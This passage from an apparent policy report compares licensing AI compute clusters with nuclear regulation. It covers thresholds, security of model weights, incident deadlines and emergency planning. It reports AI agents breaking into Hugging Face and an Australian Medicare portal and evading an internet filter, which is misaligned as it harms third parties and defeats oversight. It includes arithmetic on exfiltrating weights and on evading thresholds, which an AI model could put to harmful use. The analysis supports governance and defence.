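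Developers can also save computing by enlarging a model they have already trained instead of training one from scratch. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) puts the saving at 20% to 76%. It suggests halving the threshold for such models, to 5 × 10^25 operations in the United States and 5 × 10^24 in the European Union. If a model would take 10^26 operations to train from scratch, a developer who saved 50% would use 5 × 10^25 and still meet the halved US threshold, but one who saved 76% would use 2.4 × 10^25 and fall below it.

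### Dividing the work

A developer might divide a training run among several providers so that none of them sees enough to report, much as criminals split a large bank deposit into small ones. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, conclude that providers could probably detect this if they compared records. Seferis and Fist do not expect to prevent every such run, but they would be satisfied if a developer who avoided detection needed three years or more to train a model, because the frontier would have advanced by then.

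Their conclusion depends on the assumptions that fewer than 10 providers can host frontier training, that each knows who its customers are, and that providers report large jobs to one another or to a central body. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which proposes auditing how much computing each customer receives, likewise says the audits would probably require providers to share information.

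The think tank CNAS (2026) said in June that cloud providers had no binding obligation under US law to verify their customers or identify them to the government. A bill in Congress would treat remote access to chips as an export. If it passed and the Commerce Department wrote rules under it, providers would have to check that buyers and end users were unrestricted or licensed, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). These checks would help enforce export controls, but they would not by themselves create a record of every large training run.

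To catch runs spread over many small clusters, Rahman recommends that registration rules consider a cluster's memory as well as its speed.

### Computing after training

Even complete records of training would leave out some of what makes a model capable. A model often does better on a hard problem if it reasons for longer, or if it tries many answers and picks the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the California threshold. With 10,000 times as much computing for each answer, it might perform like a model trained with 10^27 operations, ten times the threshold.

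The example is hypothetical. The same paper notes that a model at GPT-4's level might not be able to use so much extra computing well, though developers were quickly learning to overcome this limit.

Some kinds of training also improve a model far more per operation than others. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which received a small amount of additional training in reasoning and did much better on tests of science and mathematics. Epoch AI thinks that using the same amount of computing to extend GPT-4o's original training would have made almost no difference. A threshold based on total training operations counts both kinds of training equally.

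*Beyond Training* (2026) finds that the existing threshold laws all apply to training and that none places a duty on running the finished model. One remedy would be to keep the threshold at 10^26 and add a lower one, such as 10^24, for models trained to make good use of extra computing. A license could also cover running the finished model. The size of a cluster limits how many copies of a model can run at once and how fast, which matters a good deal if the model can find weaknesses in other people's computers.

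Separate rules for training and serving may become harder to write. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the two are becoming more alike, which could make them harder to distinguish from outside. Reinforcement learning already combines them, because the model has to produce many answers before the software adjusts its weights.

A regulator can still use a compute threshold to identify the few companies that deserve a closer look. The threshold is a poor way to decide whether a particular model is safe, because that requires testing the model.

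### How well do laboratories guard their weights?

The usual standard for protecting weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research institute RAND. In it, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues describe five security levels, each named for the strongest kind of attacker that the defenses should usually stop:

- **Level 1:** amateurs.
- **Level 2:** professional criminals looking for easy targets.
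- **Level 3:** organized cybercrime groups and insiders.
- **Level 4:** ordinary operations by the most capable state hacking agencies.
- **Level 5:** operations to which one of those states gives its highest priority.

The report lists 38 distinct ways of attacking weights, according to Irregular's summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. Irregular helped run Anthropic's tests, and its chief executive co-authored the report.

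According to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, no public source states which level a laboratory has reached. The speaker adds that researchers sometimes keep weights on their own computers, though laboratories will probably restrict the weights to data centers. Until they do, a license that covered only the cluster could leave a copy on a laptop unprotected.

Companies do describe some individual measures. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports that Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its systems as part of its ASL-3 security standard. ASL-3 is a level on Anthropic's own scale, so it does not show that the company meets RAND's Level 3.

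In 2024, Heim and colleagues judged that a careful customer of a good cloud provider was safe from most opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not from a state-backed team. That would put ordinary good practice at about Level 2. Some laboratories have probably improved their security since then, but attackers can now use more capable AI models.

A license could require a particular level of security, and the regulator could hire experts to test it by trying to break in. RAND has studied how regulators in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries get companies to follow security standards.

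### How long would it take to copy a model?

Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and each takes up 1 byte. The weights then take up a trillion bytes (1 terabyte), or 8 trillion bits. At 10 gigabits per second, a fast connection but an ordinary one for a data center, copying them would take:

8,000,000,000,000 / 10,000,000,000 = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

Limiting the speed at which data can leave the cluster makes the theft slower:

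| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 1 terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

The delay is useful only if somebody notices the copying before it ends. OpenAI took 11 days to detect its agents' activity after they regained access to the internet. A thief who went unnoticed for that long could have copied the whole file at 10 megabits per second.

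The limit also has to be high enough for ordinary work. Suppose a cluster sends its users a million tokens a second (a token is a short piece of text, assumed here to be 4 bytes). That requires 32 megabits per second. A thief who took over the whole connection could copy the weights in about three days, but users would stop receiving answers and the operator would notice. If the thief could use only 1% of the connection without being caught, copying the weights would take about 290 days.

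Text takes up very little space compared with model weights, so a strict limit on outgoing data is practical for a cluster that only serves text. A cluster that produces video would need a much higher limit. A company that trains one model at several sites would have to guard the links between them as carefully as the buildings, because its clusters exchange data about as large as the weights.

Disconnecting the cluster from all outside networks, as Mark and Scher suggest, would stop copying over the internet. But a disconnected cluster cannot serve the public, so this suits training and storage better than a commercial service.

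None of these limits would stop an employee from carrying the weights out, since a terabyte fits on a drive smaller than a phone. A license would also need rules about who can open the weights file, who can enter the building, and what equipment people can bring in or take out.

### Why nuclear accounting cannot find a stolen copy

Nuclear regulators also have to guard against theft. A plant that makes reactor fuel must have a system of material control and accounting. Control means measures such as locks, seals and restricted access. Accounting means measuring the material from time to time and comparing the result with the records:

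missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 1,000 kilograms of uranium, receives 200 and ships 150. It should have 1,050 kilograms left. If it finds only 1,049, 1 kilogram is unaccounted for. Somebody may have stolen it, but the scales may also be slightly wrong, or some of the uranium may be stuck in the pipes. The company must investigate if the difference is too large to be explained by likely measurement error. A power plant has an easier task, because its fuel comes in numbered assemblies that staff can count.

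The same audit would not reveal a theft of model weights, because the thief would copy the file and leave the original in place, unchanged. The closing stock would still match the records exactly.

Recovering a drive of stolen weights is also less useful than recovering stolen uranium, because the thief may have other copies.

Accounting can still help if it focuses on what leaves the company's network. A company can record each approved copy, each person or program that opens the file, and the amount of data that crosses its network boundary. If 1,000 gigabytes left in a day and approved transfers account for only 200, staff need to find out what the other 800 were. A nuclear plant can close its gates while it looks for missing uranium, but a copy of the weights may already be abroad, so the investigation has to be quick.

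The chips in a cluster are much more like nuclear material than the model weights are. An inspector can count the chips and check their serial numbers, and a stolen chip leaves an empty slot. A regulator could therefore use nuclear accounting methods for the chips and rely on access controls and network records for the weights.

### What guarding the site cannot control

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, guarding the site no longer restricts access to them, so a regulator who wanted to control publication would have to review the model before its release.

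In the United States, such a rule might be challenged on free speech grounds under the First Amendment. Mark and Scher think courts would probably protect the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They reason that weights, like compiled software, give instructions to a machine and do not communicate ideas to people. The main case they discuss is not binding, so the question remains open. They also argue that a licensing system with good procedural safeguards could probably survive even if courts did protect weights.

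Distillation is another way around site security. A developer asks someone else's model many questions and trains a new model on the answers. The new model can learn some of the original's abilities without anyone copying the original's weights. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes a Chinese campaign to extract the capabilities of American models this way.

A limit on outgoing data would do little to prevent distillation. Suppose a developer needs a billion tokens of answers. At 4 bytes per token, that is 4 gigabytes, 1/250 of the size of the weights in the copying example. The transfer would take less than an hour at 10 megabits per second, and it would be part of the normal traffic to a paying customer. The company that serves the model has a better chance of stopping distillation, by checking who its customers are and looking for unusual patterns of questions.

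People can also leave with what they know. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the methods that make AI systems better. These methods are spread among documents, code and researchers' memories, and somebody could give away an important one in a short conversation. A rival would still need chips to use it, but might need fewer.

### Who is responsible under current law?

Current AI laws in California, New York and the European Union place their main duties on the company that develops a model. They do not require the owner of a data center to get a license to run frontier workloads.

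| Law | Which models | Workloads | Weights | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Large developers must explain how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including from internal use | Large developers must explain how they secure unreleased weights | Developer |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Frontier models of large developers | Similar to California | Similar to California | Developer |
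| European Union, AI Act | Presumed to pose systemic risk above 10^25 operations | Developer must evaluate and test the model | Developer must protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack | Developer, which the law calls the provider |

California's law relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish their safety and security practices and may not make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. According to Rahman, the penalties can reach $1 million. The law does not specify how strong the security must be, so a developer could truthfully describe a modest plan and follow it, and a capable state might still be able to steal the weights.

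The European duty goes further, because a developer must actually provide adequate security, including for the physical infrastructure, which includes the cluster. A developer that rents its chips must therefore get their owner to cooperate, presumably by contract, but remains responsible to the regulator.

None of these laws bans the publication of weights outright, and none requires a regulator's permission before a training run begins.

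European rules require operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy performance for environmental purposes. Heim and colleagues note that the report includes the amount of data entering and leaving the site. A yearly total would do little to help detect a theft, but the rules show that governments can require this kind of information from operators.

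The United States briefly had a more relevant rule. A 2023 executive order required companies to report the existence and location of any cluster with fast enough connections between its machines and a capacity above 10^20 operations per second. That is about 100,000 chips at 10^15 operations per second each. The order also required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations and how they protected the model weights. The government rescinded it in January 2025.

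A license could give separate duties to the developer and the site operator. The developer knows the code and the data, and decides whether to release the model. The operator can count chips, measure power and outgoing data, and switch the cluster off. When they are different companies, a regulator can compare their reports. If the developer reports using 5 × 10^25 operations and the operator estimates 2 × 10^26 from its records, the companies have to explain the difference.

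The regulator can't make this comparison when one company both develops the model and runs the cluster, as xAI does in Memphis. Heim and colleagues would apply the same record-keeping rules to a company that supplies itself, but the company would then be checking its own work. The outside probes and power meters that researchers tested in 2026 would be most valuable at these sites, because the regulator could own and read them without relying on the company.

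## What would emergency planning look like without a zone?

Controls on workloads and weights will sometimes fail, so a license would also need a plan for responding to failures. Much of a reactor's emergency plan would work without a zone. The plant's staff judge how serious an event is and notify the authorities within a deadline. Officials with clear authority decide how to protect people, and everyone practices beforehand. The zone defines the area where officials plan to protect people. An AI license could require the other parts of the plan, and some AI laws already include elements of them.

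### Judging how serious an event is

The NRC's *Emergency Classification* describes four classes of emergency, which power plants and research reactors both use. The table starts with the least serious.

| Class | What has happened or could happen | What the declaration sets in motion |
|---|---|---|
| Notification of Unusual Event | A problem that could reduce the plant's safety, or a sign of a security threat | Staff get ready and start handling information systematically |
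| Alert | A substantial loss of safety, or a security threat to people or equipment on the site | Emergency workers stand by, and outside authorities get current information |
| Site Area Emergency | A major failure of equipment that protects the public | Response centers open, monitoring teams go out, and evacuation staff report for duty |
| General Emergency | Substantial core damage, or staff losing physical control of the plant | Protective actions for the public begin, following a plan made in advance |

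Plant staff classify an event from its warning signs, so they do not have to wait for radiation to reach anyone. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Emergency Planning for Nuclear Power Plants* gives the example of a plant that is down to its only backup source of electricity. If it loses that too, staff declare a Site Area Emergency, and if the loss continues for long, a General Emergency. Staff base the class on the most serious condition, regardless of how many minor ones there are.

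The two highest emergency classes still depend partly on location. In a Site Area Emergency, the NRC expects doses outside the site boundary to stay below the protective action guides. In a General Emergency, doses there could exceed the guides.

An emergency scale for AI would need a different boundary, and the limit of the developer's control is an obvious candidate. For example, the lowest class could be an unexplained attempt to reach the internet, followed by an unauthorized connection, a break-in at another organization and, at the top, the loss of a copy of the weights. OpenAI's staff received a warning on June 27 and let the test continue. On this illustrative scale, that warning would at least have been an unusual event that somebody had to report.

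### How soon must the authorities know?

NRC training material gives plant staff 15 minutes from the first indications of an event to classify it and declare an emergency. Under Appendix E of the NRC's Part 50 rules, the plant must then be able to notify state and local authorities within another 15 minutes. Federal regulations require staff to tell the NRC immediately afterward, and no later than one hour after the declaration. Local officials should therefore hear of an emergency within about half an hour of the first indications.

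The deadlines for AI companies are much longer.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The developer determines that an incident has occurred | 72 hours | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
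| European Union, code of practice | The developer learns that its model was involved | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Voluntary, but the AI Act itself requires reports without undue delay |
| Australia | Undecided | Undecided | Government plans a bill in 2027 |

California's 15-day deadline is 1,440 times as long as the NRC's 15-minute one. The NRC wants local officials to know in time to protect people during the accident, but under the AI deadlines a government would mostly learn about an incident afterward. The agents that attacked Hugging Face averaged about 163 actions an hour. At that rate, they could take nearly 12,000 more before a 72-hour deadline expired.

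A late report can still help other organizations fix the same weakness, but only if the incident counts as reportable. California's definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An agent that breaks into a website without hurting anyone might not qualify. The European code sets its deadlines by the kind of harm, whereas the NRC's lowest emergency class covers events that have not harmed anyone and may never do so.

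Who receives the report also matters. California's reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and Europe's go to the AI Office in Brussels. The owner of a computer that an agent has just broken into needs to know most urgently, but neither report goes to them.

Governments may also need to warn one another. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* reports that on September 25, 2026 the United States announced an AI incident channel with China and a wider dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. Such a channel could keep one government from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack by the other. It depends on companies telling their own governments first, and a case in Australia shows how long that can take.

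### The Medicare break-in

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance program. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes what followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November.

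The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It read parts of the portal's program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later called the incident minor for privacy but still serious.

OpenAI's notice came about 83 days after the break-in. In Australian Eastern Standard Time, the agent got in at around 4 or 5 a.m. on June 19, and OpenAI's email arrived at 2:42 a.m. on September 10. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) gives dates 84 days apart because it uses the US date for the break-in, June 18, and the Australian date for the notice.

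| Stage | Dates in Australia | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| From the break-in until OpenAI's security team had documented it | June 19 to August 12 | At most 54 days |
| From then until OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | August 12 to September 10 | At least 29 days |
| From the email until the agency noticed it | September 10 to September 11 | About 36 hours |
| From then until the agency took the portal offline | September 11 to September 15 | About 4 days |

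OpenAI had documented the incident by August 12, but its staff may have found the break-in earlier. If so, more of the 83 days was spent notifying Australia rather than detecting the break-in. Either way, the portal stayed online for 88 days after the agent got in.

### What would have shortened each delay?

A reporting deadline would not have shortened the first 54 days, because it starts to run only when a company knows about an incident. OpenAI found this incident by reviewing billions of test and training runs after the Hugging Face attack. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company was spending over $500,000 a day on its review in October, using about 7,000 chips to cover around 50 petabytes of data. It had told more than 100 organizations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

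A duty to monitor agents while they run would probably have helped much more. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on October 6 that the company now monitors its tests in real time, with an alarm that goes off if a model uses the internet in a way it should not. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that, according to Kwon, this had let OpenAI warn New South Wales within 48 hours about another break-in. This is one example, and it comes from the company itself.

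The reporting deadline also needs to come with a monitoring requirement, because a company that must report only what it discovers has some reason not to look. The NRC avoids this problem by starting its 15-minute classification period when indications of an emergency appear.

The portal's owner could have detected the break-in too. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese wanted the investigation to find out why government systems had missed it. Kwon agreed that without OpenAI's email, Australia might never have learned of the break-in.

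A deadline would have been much more useful during the next 29 days. Kwon said that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand the facts better, and that it would now notify people even with partial information. If we count from August 12, the deadlines in the AI rules would have worked out as follows:

| Deadline | Latest date for a report | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours (New York) | August 15 | 26 days |
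| 5 days (European cybersecurity breach) | August 17 | 24 days |
| 15 days (California) | August 27 | 14 days |

These dates are hypothetical. New York's law had not taken effect, the incident might not have met any of the definitions, and none of the reports would have gone to Services Australia. A license would have to impose a separate duty to tell the affected organization. In September, OpenAI set a voluntary target of publishing incidents within six business days once they are ready for disclosure, or 12 if they need a minor investigation. A victim could still wait weeks if the company took that long to decide an incident was ready.

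After OpenAI sent its email, the Australian government caused the remaining delay. The email went to an address for security tips from the public, which Services Australia's security team checked once a day, and not to the agency's 24-hour security center. Reactor operators use the NRC's Emergency Notification System, or ordinary telephones if it fails. An AI equivalent could be a telephone number for each government, staffed at all times.

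Services Australia also rated the incident "low" in impact. The country's cyber intelligence agency heard about it on September 15, but the prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute didn't hear until September 19. A classification scheme could have required any break-in by an AI agent to be reported to all three on the first day, whatever its apparent impact.

### What Australia plans to change

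Australia's government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident in November. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* quotes Albanese as saying that they include mandatory reporting. But according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the recommendation is only to "consider" mandatory reporting with a time limit. Another recommendation would encourage companies to report near misses by protecting those that do. The government plans to create a regulator that could impose significant penalties, but it has not said how long companies would have to report.

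OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting, and acknowledged that reporting to Australia was voluntary at the time. The inquiry also asked the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Experts with access to OpenAI's monitoring could shorten both of its delays, since they would not depend on the company to decide what was worth reporting.

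### Stopping the harm at its source

Nobody can retrieve a radioactive cloud once it has left a reactor, so officials have to move or shelter the people in its path. A company running an AI model can often do better by stopping the workload, closing a user's account, canceling the passwords and keys an agent is using, or disconnecting a system from the network. Any of these can protect every potential victim at once, even if nobody knows who they are. For example, OpenAI could have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face by stopping its test in time.

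OpenAI took this kind of action several times in 2026, though not always as an emergency measure. In August it said it had paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. By then the attack had been over for a month, so the pause resembled keeping a reactor shut down while engineers look for the cause of an accident.

OpenAI's actions in September were closer to an emergency response. On September 20 an agent in training got past a filter meant to restrict its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run. It later paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The Associated Press connected the wider pause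 to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website* reports that later that month OpenAI held back a version of its Astra model that had failed safety tests. This was prevention, since the public did not yet have the model.

In all of these cases, OpenAI decided whether to stop. It also kept the decision to restart, saying it would resume the training it paused in September once it was confident in its additional safeguards. Responsibility for a reactor is more divided. *Emergency Preparedness at Nuclear Plants*, from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, says the plant's operator classifies the event and notifies the authorities, while state and local officials decide what the public should do. The NRC can also order a reactor to shut down.

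An AI license could divide these decisions similarly. Staff on duty would have authority to stop a workload without waiting for an executive, and the company would need the regulator's agreement to restart after a serious incident. The European Commission can already require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model from the market, but that power seems better suited to a product on sale than to an internal test that is going wrong.

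Suddenly shutting everything down can also do harm, because hospitals or utilities that depend on a model could lose it when they need it most. An emergency plan could list the workloads that should keep running and the connections that staff can safely cut, much as reactor planners account for the dangers of a hasty evacuation.

### When the source is out of reach

Stopping workloads and closing accounts will not affect a copy of the weights that a thief already has, so the developer has to act before the copying ends.

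Over a fast connection, that can take less time than the NRC gives a plant's staff to classify an event, so a limit on outgoing data would be part of the emergency plan as well as an everyday security measure.

After a thief steals a model's weights, a company that rents chips to the thief may still be able to cut off access to them. Otherwise, defenders have to protect the computers the thief might attack. Governments would warn likely targets, software companies would fix the weaknesses that the model is good at finding, and organizations would disconnect systems they could not fix in time.

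An agent's effects can also outlast the agent. Stopping the Medicare run would not have closed the hole in the portal, which another attacker could have found. When an agent steals passwords, the victim has to change them even if the developer has already stopped the agent.

### Rehearsing for victims nobody can name

The NRC requires nuclear power plants to hold emergency exercises every two years. Officials near a plant know which roads people will use and which schools will need buses, so they can plan exercises around them. Nobody planning for an AI incident can know whether the next victim will be a health agency, a bank or a small software firm. One could object that any exercise would probably train people who won't be the ones responding, for an attack unlike the one that occurs.

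Pandemic planners have the same problem. They cannot list who will fall ill, so they plan by function, deciding in advance who will track cases, who will find hospital beds and who will inform the public. Cybersecurity agencies take a similar approach, often organized by sector, such as energy or health. In June 2026 the agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, advised organizations to test their response plans and train their teams before an AI-driven attack, Cyber Daily reports. In *How to Act Now to Prepare for Frontier AI*, New Zealand's national cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, also advises replacing outdated systems or isolating them where possible. Following that advice might have protected the Medicare portal, since Services Australia's executives were discussing its retirement within a week of OpenAI's email.

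A written plan is weak evidence that an organization is ready. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) noted in 2024 that 82% of the government bodies that assessed themselves said they had an incident response plan. But GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024) reports that the ANAO's audit found Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective". The agency agreed to 10 recommendations, yet two years later an urgent email still waited a day and a half. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, says attackers can now exploit a new weakness within about 10 hours of its discovery.

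An exercise could have exposed that problem even if nobody had predicted the attack. Organizers could send an agency an unexpected email at 2:42 a.m. saying that an AI agent had broken into one of its websites. They would time how long the staff took to read it, take the site offline and inform the rest of the government. The same exercise would be useful to a bank or a hospital.

Planning by function works less well when there are many victims at once. A reactor operator calls a short list of agencies it already knows, but OpenAI had to contact more than 100 organizations. If one team spent 15 minutes finding and calling each organization, 100 calls would take 25 hours. Companies could reach victims faster by calling one contact in each sector, who would pass on the warning, and an exercise could test whether the warning arrives. Small organizations without such a contact would still be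 hard to reach, and many have no security staff to act on a warning.
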